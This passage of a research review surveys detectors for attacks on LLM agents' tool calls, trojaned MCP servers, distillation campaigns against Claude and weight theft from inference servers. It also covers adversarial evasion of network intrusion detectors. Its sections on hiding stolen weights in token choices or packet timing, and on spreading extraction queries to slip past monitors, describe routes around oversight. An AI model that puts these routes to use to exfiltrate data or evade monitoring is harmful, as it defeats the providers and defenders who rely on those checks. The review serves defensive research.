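Zavrak found that detecting attacks from records of tool calls, which a gateway could collect, also depends on content. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (May 2026), metadata means the tool's name, a number computed from its inputs and the length of its response, but not packet sizes or timing. The content is the text of the inputs and responses, which a small language model converted into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

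The main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In the attacked sessions, an adversary had changed a tool's inputs, its responses or both, for example by replacing a file path or reversing the result of a safety check. A neural network using only metadata had an AUROC of 0.64. With access to content, the neural networks scored between 0.89 and 0.92, and XGBoost scored 0.975.

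The metadata detector would have looked much better in a less careful experiment. The dataset contained 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching the web, and many sessions shared the same task. When Zavrak divided the sessions at random, the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data:

| Input | AUROC, random split | AUROC, separate tasks | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
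| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

With a random split, the classifier could learn which tools went with which task instead of how to recognise attacks. Keeping the tasks separate removed almost two thirds of the metadata detector's apparent advantage over guessing. ShieldNet avoided a similar mistake by using different servers for training and testing, but the same process generated the attacks in both sets, so similarities between the attack scripts may have helped the detector.

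Even with access to content, a neural network caught only 37% of the attacks that changed inputs alone, compared with 87% of those that changed both inputs and responses. A change to an input can be as small as replacing one file path with another, which barely alters the meaning of the request. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same type of network had an AUROC of only 0.76.

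The scores on the main dataset may also be too high. The normal sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacked ones came from GLM-4-Flash, so the detector could have learned something about that model's writing style. XGBoost wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal sessions, which would burden a busy service with many false alarms.

The two detectors look for different evidence. Zavrak's would find nothing in the records of a trojaned clock tool that gives the right time, since both the request and the response are normal. ShieldNet is trained to recognise suspicious network activity, which a changed file path might not cause. To detect both kinds of attack, a company would probably need both kinds of detector.

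### The price of a faster alarm

Both Zavrak's detector and the basic version of ShieldNet classify a session or run after it has ended. The live version of ShieldNet can raise an alarm earlier, but smaller windows produce more false positives. Yuan and colleagues tested three sizes on 2,603 harmless runs and 2,900 malicious ones:

| Events per window | Events between checks | False positive rate | Recall | Average delay after the attack ends |
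|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 50 | 2.9% | 99.4% | 5.8 seconds |
| 50 | 25 | 10.1% | 99.6% | 2.7 seconds |
| 30 | 15 | 16.5% | 99.7% | 0.4 seconds |

Smaller windows require more checks, and a single mistaken check is enough to flag a tool. A run with 300 events takes five checks with the largest window and 19 with the smallest. Smaller windows also give the classifier less context and may include a connection but not the request that explains it.

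ShieldNet uses the largest window by default. With 500 harmless runs a day, this would raise about 15 false alarms. The smallest window would shorten the delay by 5.4 seconds but raise about 83.

On average, even the fastest setting raises the alarm after the attack has finished. A trojan that steals a password needs only one short message, so by then the company can do little except change the password and remove the tool. An early alarm is more useful against a trojan that keeps working, such as one that copies every email or explores the network before it steals anything. To prevent the first theft, ShieldNet would have to classify each connection before letting it through, which would slow every tool. Yuan and colleagues leave blocking to future work and suggest combining ShieldNet with restrictions on what each tool may do.

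### Beyond the tested tools

ShieldNet can detect only malicious traffic that it can record. The benchmark covers local MCP servers, which run on the user's machine. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, so if its code copies the user's data to a third party, that traffic never passes through the user's proxy. The proxy can still read the traffic between the agent and the server, but that may look normal in both directions.

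Remote MCP servers are common, and agents may come to depend on them more. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 running on the public internet in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They also cite guidance from Anthropic that suggests developers are shifting toward using MCP mainly to connect agents to online services, since agents can often handle files and programs on the user's machine in other ways.

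The trojans in the benchmark ran their malicious code on every tool call, but a real one may wait for weeks or act only on certain data. Continuous monitoring could in principle catch such a trojan whenever it becomes active, but a company that tests each tool only once, before approving it, would miss it. The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp would also have passed such a test, because they contained no malicious code.

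Other malicious servers start their malware before the agent calls any tool. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two that posed as helpers for cryptocurrency traders. In a test on Windows, they started their malware as soon as an agent launched them, and one downloaded an encrypted program about 18 seconds later. A detector that begins recording at the first tool call would miss this, but one that runs all the time might notice the download.

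Part of that malware works without a network. It watches the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaces them with the attackers' own, so the victim unknowingly sends money to the attackers. Their addresses had received about $49,900 by mid-November. ShieldNet can't detect purely local behaviour such as this or the deletion of files.

A monitor inside the operating system could cover some of these gaps. *AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026) both use eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. AgentLoupe records the text a program sends before its TLS library encrypts it, and the replies after the library decrypts them. This avoids the need for a decrypting proxy, whose certificate the machine would have to trust.

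AgentLoupe also records when programs open files, start other programs or make connections, and gives these actions the same label as the prompt that led to them. It could therefore link a request for the time to the clock tool opening an unrelated file. To read a program's encrypted text, the monitor has to be attached to the right function in that program's encryption library, so a trojan with its own encryption code could keep its text hidden. Its connections and file access would still be visible.

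Yuan and colleagues' results also need confirmation from other groups. Two of the eight researchers list an affiliation with Virtue AI, which sells security for AI systems, and the team built both the detector and the benchmark. A more demanding test would use trojans written by others, on ordinary office machines, with far more clean tools than malicious ones. Their test had only 992 clean examples, so even on similar tools the true false positive rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 3.3%.

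## Theft of a model through its own answers

Someone can steal a language model through ordinary requests and answers, without the connections to machines unrelated to the agent's task that may give away a trojaned tool. In extraction, a customer asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In weight theft, an intruder takes over one of the provider's servers and hides pieces of the model's weights in the answers the server sends to an accomplice.

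### Large distillation campaigns

Extraction is usually a form of distillation, in which developers train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but their terms of service forbid customers to copy a model this way. The rule is hard to enforce because, as *DistillGuard* (2026) points out, a distillation query looks the same to the provider as a legitimate one.

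Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of running campaigns to copy its Claude models by collecting the models' answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

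| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had observed the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The volume, structure and focus of the prompts also differed from normal use.

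Anthropic made these attributions itself and uses them to argue for export controls. It mentions classifiers for detecting distillation and tools for finding coordinated accounts, but doesn't give their detection or false alarm rates.

The companies often bought access from resellers, which run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

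Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers further cases. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. They came from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 470 exchanges per account per day. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, notes that Anthropic linked these accounts because they all used one fixed prompt. Another operation in Anthropic's report forwarded almost 300,000 real customers' requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day.

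### Testing a window of requests

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests whether a batch of requests, called a window, differs as a whole from normal traffic. The detector needs to read the queries but not the answers, and it learns only from benign traffic.

It first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. It then compares the window with a batch of past benign queries by using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

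MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the benign batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

The similarity of two queries is 1 if their embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as the embeddings move apart. If the average similarity is 0.30 both within each batch and between them, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0, so the batches look alike. If the new window concentrates on one topic, similarity within it might rise to 0.50 while similarity to the benign batch falls to 0.25. The result is then 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30, even if no single query is unusual.

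To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of benign batches and chose the score that 95% of the pairs stayed below. This threshold would normally produce about 5% false positives, but the actual rate was much lower because the detector averages each window's score over 20 benign batches, which smooths out chance differences. With only one benign batch, the rate was 5.3%.

The main test used windows of 1,500 queries and 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods. One sends medical questions to a chat model, and another puts reading-comprehension questions into a fixed template. The other two use text derived from Wikipedia to copy smaller language models for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table compares MMD with two older approaches. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each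 query lies from the centre of normal traffic, while PRADA, a 2019 detector first tested on image models, examines the distances between queries.

| Attack queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 75 (5%) | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 150 (10%) | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 375 (25%) | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 750 (50%) | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
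| 1,500 (100%) | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

When attack queries made up a small share of a window, detection depended heavily on the attack. MMD flagged every window in which 5% of the queries used the reading-comprehension template, but only 4% of windows in which 5% of the queries were Wikipedia sentences mixed with yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

Detection required large windows. Liu and colleagues tried windows of 100 to 1,500 queries on five of the pairings. When 5% of the queries were attack queries, the detection rate rose from 1.2% with the smallest window to 74.4% with the largest. When 10% were attack queries, it rose from 4.8% to 93.6%.

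A detector that watches each account separately would therefore have to wait for enough queries. At the average rate of the campaign attributed to Alibaba, an account would fill a 1,500-query window in about three days, while one in the forwarding operation would need almost nine months.

A provider can fill windows faster by pooling many accounts, but this dilutes the attack with other people's queries. The mixed windows in the test represent this, although Liu and colleagues didn't simulate separate accounts. The lowest share of attack queries they tested was 5%, and an attack could easily make up less of a large service's traffic. Even when the detector flags a pooled window, it doesn't identify the responsible accounts.

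An attacker can also choose queries that resemble normal ones. In one test, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 67.4%. At a 10% share or more, the detector still flagged every window.

A more serious problem arises if extraction was already under way when the provider collected its benign reference traffic. When 1% of the reference queries came from an attack, the detection rate for attacks making up 5% of queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% of the reference queries came from an attack, the rate fell to 0.3%, and 62.7% of clean windows raised false alarms. The detector had learned to treat a 5% share of attack queries as normal, so traffic without them registered as abnormal.

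### Accounts that act together

The 0.3% false positive rate probably doesn't carry over to a real service. Liu and colleagues drew their benign windows at random from the same collections as their reference traffic, but real users' interests change from week to week. Khilar tested an MMD detector on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, treating each anonymised IP address as an account. Khilar set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but the detector flagged 11.6% of the benign samples.

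Khilar then added 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 extraction queries a week, each sending about as many queries as a typical user. MMD detected 60% of campaigns based on generated maths questions, 32% of those based on coding questions and 1% of those based on a broad mix of instructions. Detectors that examined one account at a time detected at most 1% of any type of campaign.

Khilar developed a method called hollowed selection to find accounts that act together. It measures how each account's mix of topics differs from the previous four weeks' traffic. It then scales these differences to the same size, so only their direction matters, and looks for a group of accounts that shifted in the same direction. An attacker who mixes ordinary questions into every account makes each shift smaller but leaves its direction largely unchanged.

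After settling the design, Khilar tested it on 17 later weeks:

| Traffic from the coordinated accounts | Detected |
|---|---:|
| Generated maths questions | 100% |
| Half maths questions, half real users' prompts | 57% |
| Real users' prompts, selected to include more maths | 4% |
| A harmless maths benchmark run from ten accounts | 100% |
| No coordinated accounts (false alarms) | 1.9% |

The harmless benchmark shows that the method detects coordinated changes of topic but can't distinguish copying the model from other causes. A class of students with the same homework could look similar to a copying campaign. The provider can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users that week.

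Avoiding detection reduced the attacker's gains. When Khilar trained a very small model on 3,000 maths questions and answers from an easily detected campaign, its score on a maths test rose by 10.4 percentage points. Data from the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points. This result comes from only one model and one test. Another model, which already had the skill and only had to learn the answer format, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions, so its developer would have little reason to risk a large campaign.

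Detection was also easier in these tests than it would be on a commercial service. The 50 attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of each group, but on a service with 100,000 accounts they would make up 0.05%. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined useful recall with an acceptable false alarm rate. Hollowed selection's detection rate also fell from 98% to 32% when the campaign grew gradually during the weeks used to set the threshold.

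A reseller that forwards real customers' questions and keeps copies of the answers may be impossible to detect from queries alone, because its accounts can look just like the customers' own. The provider then has to rely on other evidence, such as the shared payment methods Anthropic mentions. The two kinds of evidence can also reinforce each other. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if other evidence had revealed them, the query analysis recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. That test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size and could set its threshold in hindsight.

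A provider may also struggle to evaluate its own detector, because it rarely knows which accounts are malicious. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, trained a detector for several kinds of abuse on simulated data. The detector's AUPRC was 0.993 against the true labels, but only 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a real safety team would have.

Some defences try to make the answers less useful for training instead of detecting the attacker. *DistillGuard* tested nine configurations of defences that alter a model's output and found that most offered little protection, even against a simple attacker. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes linking the random choices a model makes when it answers similar questions from different accounts. Each account still gets answers of normal quality and variety, but the answers overlap across accounts, so extra accounts add little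 new training material.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. This estimate presumably leaves out campaigns the company hasn't found.

An observer of encrypted traffic would miss most of the evidence for extraction, because TLS hides account names and query text, and payment records stay with the provider. Near the provider, the observer could record IP addresses, volumes and timing, and might notice many clients starting and stopping together. Requests that share a fixed prompt would also be similar in length, but so would requests from any ordinary application that sends the same instructions each time. According to Anthropic, some extraction traffic goes through other companies' cloud platforms, so an observer at any one point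 on the network could not see a whole campaign.

### Limits on outgoing volume

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself, rather than the imitation that extraction produces. The weights sit on inference servers, which must send data out all day to answer customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an intruder who controls such a server and has an outside accomplice who can send it requests.

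The main obstacle for the intruder is the model's size. A 500-token answer is about 2 kilobytes of text, so a one-terabyte model is as large as 500 million such answers.

The provider can exploit this difference by limiting how much each server may send. For example, a server that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send 40,000 bytes of text per second. If the provider allows no more than that, sending the weights takes

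1,000,000,000,000 bytes / 40,000 bytes per second = 25,000,000 seconds, or about 289 days

even if the intruder replaces every answer with weights, compared with 22 hours over an unrestricted 100-megabit connection.

The limit works best where the provider can measure the text itself. In Cloudflare's token example, a 95-byte packet carried four letters. Someone who could count only encrypted bytes would have to let this server send 950,000 bytes per second to avoid blocking its normal answers. If an intruder could fill that allowance with weights, the transfer would take about 12 days.

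An intruder who controls many servers can send a different part of the model from each. With 289 servers sending at the text limit, the theft would take one day. Rinberg and colleagues give a similar example of a provider that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, from which a one-terabyte model could be stolen in about a day. (They write "Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the arithmetic works only with gigabytes.) A large provider can't set its total limit below what its customers need, so it also has to check what the answers contain.

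### Hiding weights in the choice of words

Raw weights would look like gibberish, so a simple filter could catch them. A careful intruder would instead hide them in normal text, a technique known as steganography.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "big" and "large" are equally likely, the intruder can make the server choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. A choice among four equally likely words would carry two bits. The accomplice, who knows the rule, turns the words back into bits and eventually reconstructs the model's weights from them.

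The answer reads normally to anyone else. A filter that looks for improbable text may find nothing wrong, because the model could have chosen every word.

### Recomputing the answers

Rinberg and colleagues propose a scheme that removes this freedom to choose. A server's random choices normally come from a seed, a starting number that determines all the random numbers after it. With the same model, prompt and seed, another machine should produce the same tokens. The provider therefore records the prompt, answer and seed for each request, and a separate verification server checks a random selection of these records using a trusted copy of the model.

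The verification server processes the prompt and the recorded answer together in one pass, which gives the model's probabilities at every position. It then uses the seed to work out which token the original server should have chosen at each position. It doesn't generate the answer again from scratch, because one different token would change everything after it.

Honest servers don't always match exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give slightly different results. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model outputs. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding left more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions.

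The verifier therefore accepts any token that could plausibly have won after small rounding errors. This gives an upper limit on how much an undetected intruder can send. If the verifier would accept n₁ tokens at the first position, n₂ at the second and so on, an answer can carry at most

log₂(n₁) + log₂(n₂) + log₂(n₃) + ... bits

A position in the answer with only one acceptable token carries no information, and one with two can carry one bit. For example, if a 500-token answer has two acceptable tokens at 10 positions and one at all the others, it can carry at most 10 bits. An intruder who could choose freely from a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens could send about 16 bits per token, or 8,000 bits in an answer of the same length.

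Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier reduced the possible leak to less than 0.5% of the maximum, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

That comparison assumes an intruder who can send any tokens. An intruder who has to write normal text is already slower. If normal text left room for one bit per token, reducing this to 0.08 bits (0.5% of 16) would slow the theft by a factor of about 12.

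The limit could be even lower if the accomplice doesn't know the seed and the server has little time to search for useful answers. Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit of slightly more than 0.02 bits per token under a simplified model of the 2% of positions that are uncertain. But an intruder might find prompts that produce more uncertain positions than ordinary conversations do.

### Errors and costs of verification

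Some correctly chosen tokens fail the check. About 0.1% of those from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test. The verifier labels a failed token "suspicious" if it is still among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" if it is not. With a cutoff of eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits, and the leak calculation includes those bits.

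The false positive rate is the share of honest tokens that the verifier labels dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10⁻², or 1%, in their abstract, but as 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, in their list of contributions. If errors are independent, the chance that an honest 500-token answer gets at least one dangerous label is about 5% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one. At either rate, a provider would need to combine results over many answers before investigating a server or a customer. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to the provider to decide how to combine them. Software bugs can also trigger the detector, though a provider would probably want to find those anyway.

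Checking every answer to a short prompt would add roughly a tenth to a third of the original computation, because a model typically processes existing text three to ten times faster than it generates new text. The proportion would be higher for long prompts with short answers, because the verifier has to process the whole prompt again.

Checking a random sample takes much less work than checking every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100 of them. An intruder would need about 500 million answers to send the raw weights, so if the provider checked one answer in a million, it would check about 500 of them. The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the provider will check, or they could hide the weights in the others.

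The other drawbacks are practical. The provider has to keep secure records of customers' prompts and answers, which creates another place where someone could read or steal them. The intruder must not be able to alter those records, choose the seeds or take over the verification server. The verifier also has to reproduce the provider's exact method of choosing tokens. The main experiments did not include speculative decoding, and some versions of it would allow a larger leak.

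An observer of encrypted traffic might notice a terabyte being sent to an unfamiliar address. Data hidden in the word choices of answers would be much harder to spot, because the answers would have normal lengths and go to a customer who had requested them. Checking an answer by recomputing it requires the prompt, the answer, the seed and a copy of the model, and normally only the provider has all four.

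A compromised server could also hide data in the delay before each packet, which recomputing the text can't reveal. Rinberg and colleagues assume the intruder has no such side channel. An accomplice could read the data by watching other customers' connections, without an account or any way to decrypt them. If every token travelled in its own packet and each delay carried one bit, this would leak about 12 times the 0.08 bits per token that verification allows. The study recommends sending replies at a steady pace and padding their lengths, which would also help protect users from attacks like Whisper Leak.

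## Attackers who disguise their traffic, and how detectors hold up

An intruder can send hidden data by varying packet delays. Attackers can also change timing, packet sizes and handshakes so that a detector mistakes their traffic for something harmless. They can only make changes that keep the connection working and the attack effective.

### What an attacker can change

An attacker can pad messages with extra bytes or delay them, but still has to send all the data the attack needs to deliver. Splitting the data among several connections makes each one smaller without reducing the total. Padding uses more bandwidth, and delays make the attack take longer. An intruder who could copy a one-terabyte model in 22 hours would need about 93 days at 1% of that speed. A stolen password fits in one short message, so disguising its theft takes almost no extra bandwidth or time.

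The handshake is easier to change than the traffic that follows it. Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, estimate that an attacker using a common hacking tool can alter the tool's handshake in minutes. The attacker can also disguise the sizes and timing of messages, but this makes the connection slower and less stable and increases the amount of data sent.

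Attackers usually control only one end of a connection. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) let simulated attackers change 42 of 82 traffic measurements, reasoning that they control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers. When malware contacts its owner's server, however, the attacker controls both ends and can pad and delay the replies too.

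The measurements also depend on each other. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who wants a connection to last longer but also wants shorter gaps between packets in both directions. Outsiders rarely know which measurements a detector uses, and they don't see how it classifies their traffic. Changes they make without this information can even make an attack easier to detect.

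### From a table of features to real packets

Laboratory attacks on traffic classifiers often succeed, but many of them change only the table of numbers that the classifier reads, without producing any traffic. Suppose a connection carries 10,000 bytes in five seconds, or 2,000 bytes per second. If an attack changes the rate in the table to 1,000 but leaves the byte count and duration alone, no real connection could match the result.

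Zaro checked eight relationships of this kind. All eight held in unaltered traffic, but the attacks broke them in 74% to 93% of cases on average. Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent numbers after every change. The attacks worked about as well as before, so their success didn't depend on breaking the relationships. Against one neural network, the largest changes reduced detection to 18.7% without this correction and 20.7% with it.

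Zaro acknowledges that even a consistent table may not correspond to traffic that a program could send. The traffic also has to still work as an attack. For example, an attacker who floods a server with requests can look less suspicious by adding long delays, but the flood may then no longer overwhelm the server.

### Command traffic from infected machines

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues studied command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware and the server that directs it. They used 17,577 TLS connections from 62 recordings of infections involving Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals also use. They labelled a connection malicious if it went to an address listed in the published report on that infection.

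The study used three kinds of evidence: flow statistics such as packet sizes, the readable part of the handshake, and callback timing. Malware often contacts its server at regular intervals, so the researchers measured how many connections each machine made to the same destination and how regularly it made them. They grouped these measurements with the flow statistics, then compared that set with the handshake data and with the two combined.

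To prevent data leakage, they kept all connections from the same recording together in either the training or the test data. They also used only the training recordings to calculate how common each handshake fingerprint was. When they deliberately included the test recordings in that calculation, the handshake view's F1-score rose by 0.28. Some server fingerprints appeared almost only in malicious traffic, so their frequencies revealed information about the test labels.

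The exact size of this leak is uncertain. The final handshake models scored 0.762 and 0.829 without it. Adding 0.28 to either score would exceed the maximum of 1, so the leakage test must have used a weaker version.

Combining the views helped much less:

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Handshake, better of two models | 0.829 |
| Flow statistics and callback timing, better of two models | 0.856 |
| All features in one model, better of two models | 0.859 |
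| Average of four models' predictions | 0.878 |
| Flagging every connection | 0.711 |

Combining the views gave a gain of 0.022 over the best single view, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.13 between test groups. The models often failed on the same connections, so combining them could correct few errors. Adding callback timing to the other flow statistics improved one model by 0.109, but part of that gain came from a connection count that partly reflected the size of each recording.

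None of these detectors was ready for a real network. At a 1% false positive rate, the model with all the features caught 13.2% of malicious connections. The averaged predictions had the best F1-score but caught none at that rate. Malicious traffic was unusually common in the data, at 55.1% of connections. Counting each pair of machine and destination once would have lowered the share to 4.2%. The labels were also incomplete, since 20 of the recordings contained no TLS connection to a listed address.

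### Why testing one disguise misleads

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues simulated disguised traffic by replacing features of malicious connections with values from randomly chosen benign ones. When they forged only the handshake, the flow detector's score stayed at 0.856, because the detector doesn't read the handshake. When they forged the flow features instead, the score fell to 0.077, which implies that the detector caught only about one in 20 malicious connections. A study that forged only the handshake would have missed this weakness.

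The combined detector could still detect some attacks when the researchers forged one view, but every detector's score fell to about 0.07 when they forged both. Combining the views increased the number of features an attacker had to forge from 15 to 54. That makes an attack harder, but doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to do the extra work.

The simulation probably overstates how easily attackers could disguise their traffic. The researchers assumed perfect imitation and changed the table of features, not the packets. A malicious connection that copied the size of a small benign one might not have room for the data it needed to carry. The researchers therefore treat their result as an upper limit on the attacker's power.

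### Detecting the disguise itself

A defender can also look for signs that someone has altered the traffic. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested two ways of doing this in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (July 2026). An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. One trained only on normal traffic should rebuild unfamiliar traffic poorly, so a large error can serve as an alarm.

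The attack in the study, PANDA, changes the time gaps between packets to make this error look normal. It leaves addresses, ports and packet lengths alone. The autoencoder reads 235 packets at a time and represents each one as 235 bits, 32 of which encode the time gap.

The first defence measures how much of the autoencoder's error falls in the timing bits:

S = error in the timing bits / total error

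A score of at least 0.16 triggers an alarm. For cameras, the average score was about 0.04 on unaltered traffic and 0.32 on altered traffic. The second defence trains a smaller autoencoder on the timing bits alone and flags traffic that it rebuilds poorly.

| | Error location | Separate timing model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered windows wrongly flagged | 2 of 39,058 | 1 of 1,342 |
| Altered windows missed | 111 of 39,058 | 19 of 1,342 |
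| F1 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Form of altered traffic tested | In memory | Saved and read again |

The overall scores were high, but on traffic from one smart light bulb, the first defence caught only 28% of disguised port scans and 24% of disguised attempts to identify the services running on a device.

The last row of the table matters more because it shows what happened when the researchers saved the altered traffic and read it again. A saved packet recording stores times in whole microseconds, and each packet must come later than the one before, so saving the traffic partly undid the changes. The autoencoder's error returned almost to its level for the original attack, which means the disguise had lost most of its effect.

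Bunzel and Siwakoti tested the first defence only on data that had never been converted into saved recordings, so its score doesn't show how well it would detect a disguise in real packets. The second defence worked on the saved recordings, but the original detector might have caught many of the attacks without help once they had been saved. The second defence may also have recognised traces of the conversion. An attack that still evaded the original detector after being saved would be a better test of both defences.

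Both defences use only timing, which Bunzel and Siwakoti knew the attack would change. They acknowledge that an attacker could alter other parts of the traffic or design changes to avoid the new detectors. They tested one family of attacks on one collection of household devices, and the thresholds would probably need adjusting on another network.

### Padding and delays in relay chains

Timing was also the main weakness in an April 2026 study of stepping stones, hijacked machines that an attacker uses as relays to hide where a connection began. A detector can look for a relay by checking whether traffic entering a network resembles traffic leaving one of its machines. The relay may re-encrypt the data and split it into different packets, but the traffic's bursts and pauses often remain similar.

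In *Tracing the Chain*, Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026) trained a neural network called ESPRESSO to make this comparison. It divides a maximum of 36 seconds of traffic into 30-millisecond intervals and records the packets and bytes sent in each direction. These intervals keep the two connections aligned in time even when they contain different numbers of packets.

The researchers tested disguises on relay chains that used SSH, an encrypted protocol for controlling computers remotely. They set the false positive rate at one in 100,000:

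| Disguise | Recall |
|---|---:|
| None | 71.0% |
| Padding that doubled the number of packets | 49.6% |
| Same padding with light delays, first setting | 16.8% |
| Same padding with light delays, second setting | 5.4% |
| Same padding with heavy delays | 0.4% |

Mathews and colleagues consider the detector highly resistant to padding, although padding made it miss about three in ten of the chains it had previously caught. Random delays reduced detection far more. Even the heavy setting delayed packets by less than 0.4 seconds on average, which would annoy someone typing commands but might not matter to an automated program.

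The researchers give the example of a network with a million pairs of connections an hour, ten of which belong to relay chains. At this threshold, the detector would raise about ten false alarms an hour and catch about seven chains if the attackers didn't disguise their traffic, or five if they used padding. If they used heavy delays, it would catch one chain every 25 hours and raise about 250 false alarms in that time.

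Ordinary software can blur timing in a similar way. When the chains carried their data inside DNS queries, the detector caught only 0.4% of them, even with no added disguise. The program that created the queries checked for new data at regular intervals, which hid the original pattern of bursts.

All the traffic in the study was simulated, and the unrelated connections came from other relay chains, so ordinary remote work or database traffic might cause more false alarms. The researchers added delays to finished recordings. In a live session, delaying a command would also delay its answer, so the effect on the detector could differ. An improved training method raised recall on undisguised SSH chains to 94.6%, but the published tests of disguises start from the earlier version.

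### How defenders can respond

Defenders can rely on signals that are hard to fake. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) scores each traffic feature from 0 to 1 by how easily an attacker can alter it. The score is the geometric mean of five ratings, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. The destination address scores zero because changing it would send the traffic elsewhere. The longest gap between the attacker's packets scores high.

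In two public datasets, 35% to 38% of features were easy to alter and 43% to 53% were hard. A neural network that used only the hard-to-alter features had an F1-score of 0.954 on one dataset, compared with 0.956 when it used all the features.

These results need some caution because the detectors used the region of the destination address. The earlier retests of classifiers showed that addresses in general can reveal how researchers built a dataset, and regions can too. The method also treats many features of the server's replies as hard to fake, which is reasonable when the attacker targets someone else's server but not when the attacker owns the server.

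Retraining can help if the attacker has studied an older version of the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy gave simulated attackers full knowledge of three models and then retrained the models on newer traffic. One attack cut a model's accuracy from 99.8% to 15.0%, but accuracy returned to 99.8% after a day's retraining. All three models recovered to at least 93% accuracy, although one still missed 12% of attacks in one test.

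The attackers in that experiment didn't update their own knowledge. Retraining would probably do little against random padding or delays, which don't depend on the details of a model. Retraining can also make a detector worse if the new data contains unnoticed attacks, as happened with the detectors of model copying.

Resistance to altered attacks doesn't imply an ability to recognise new ones. Zaro compared the two at a 1% false positive rate, using changes that at most roughly doubled a typical measurement:

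| Detector | Recall on altered known attacks | Recall on unfamiliar kinds of attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
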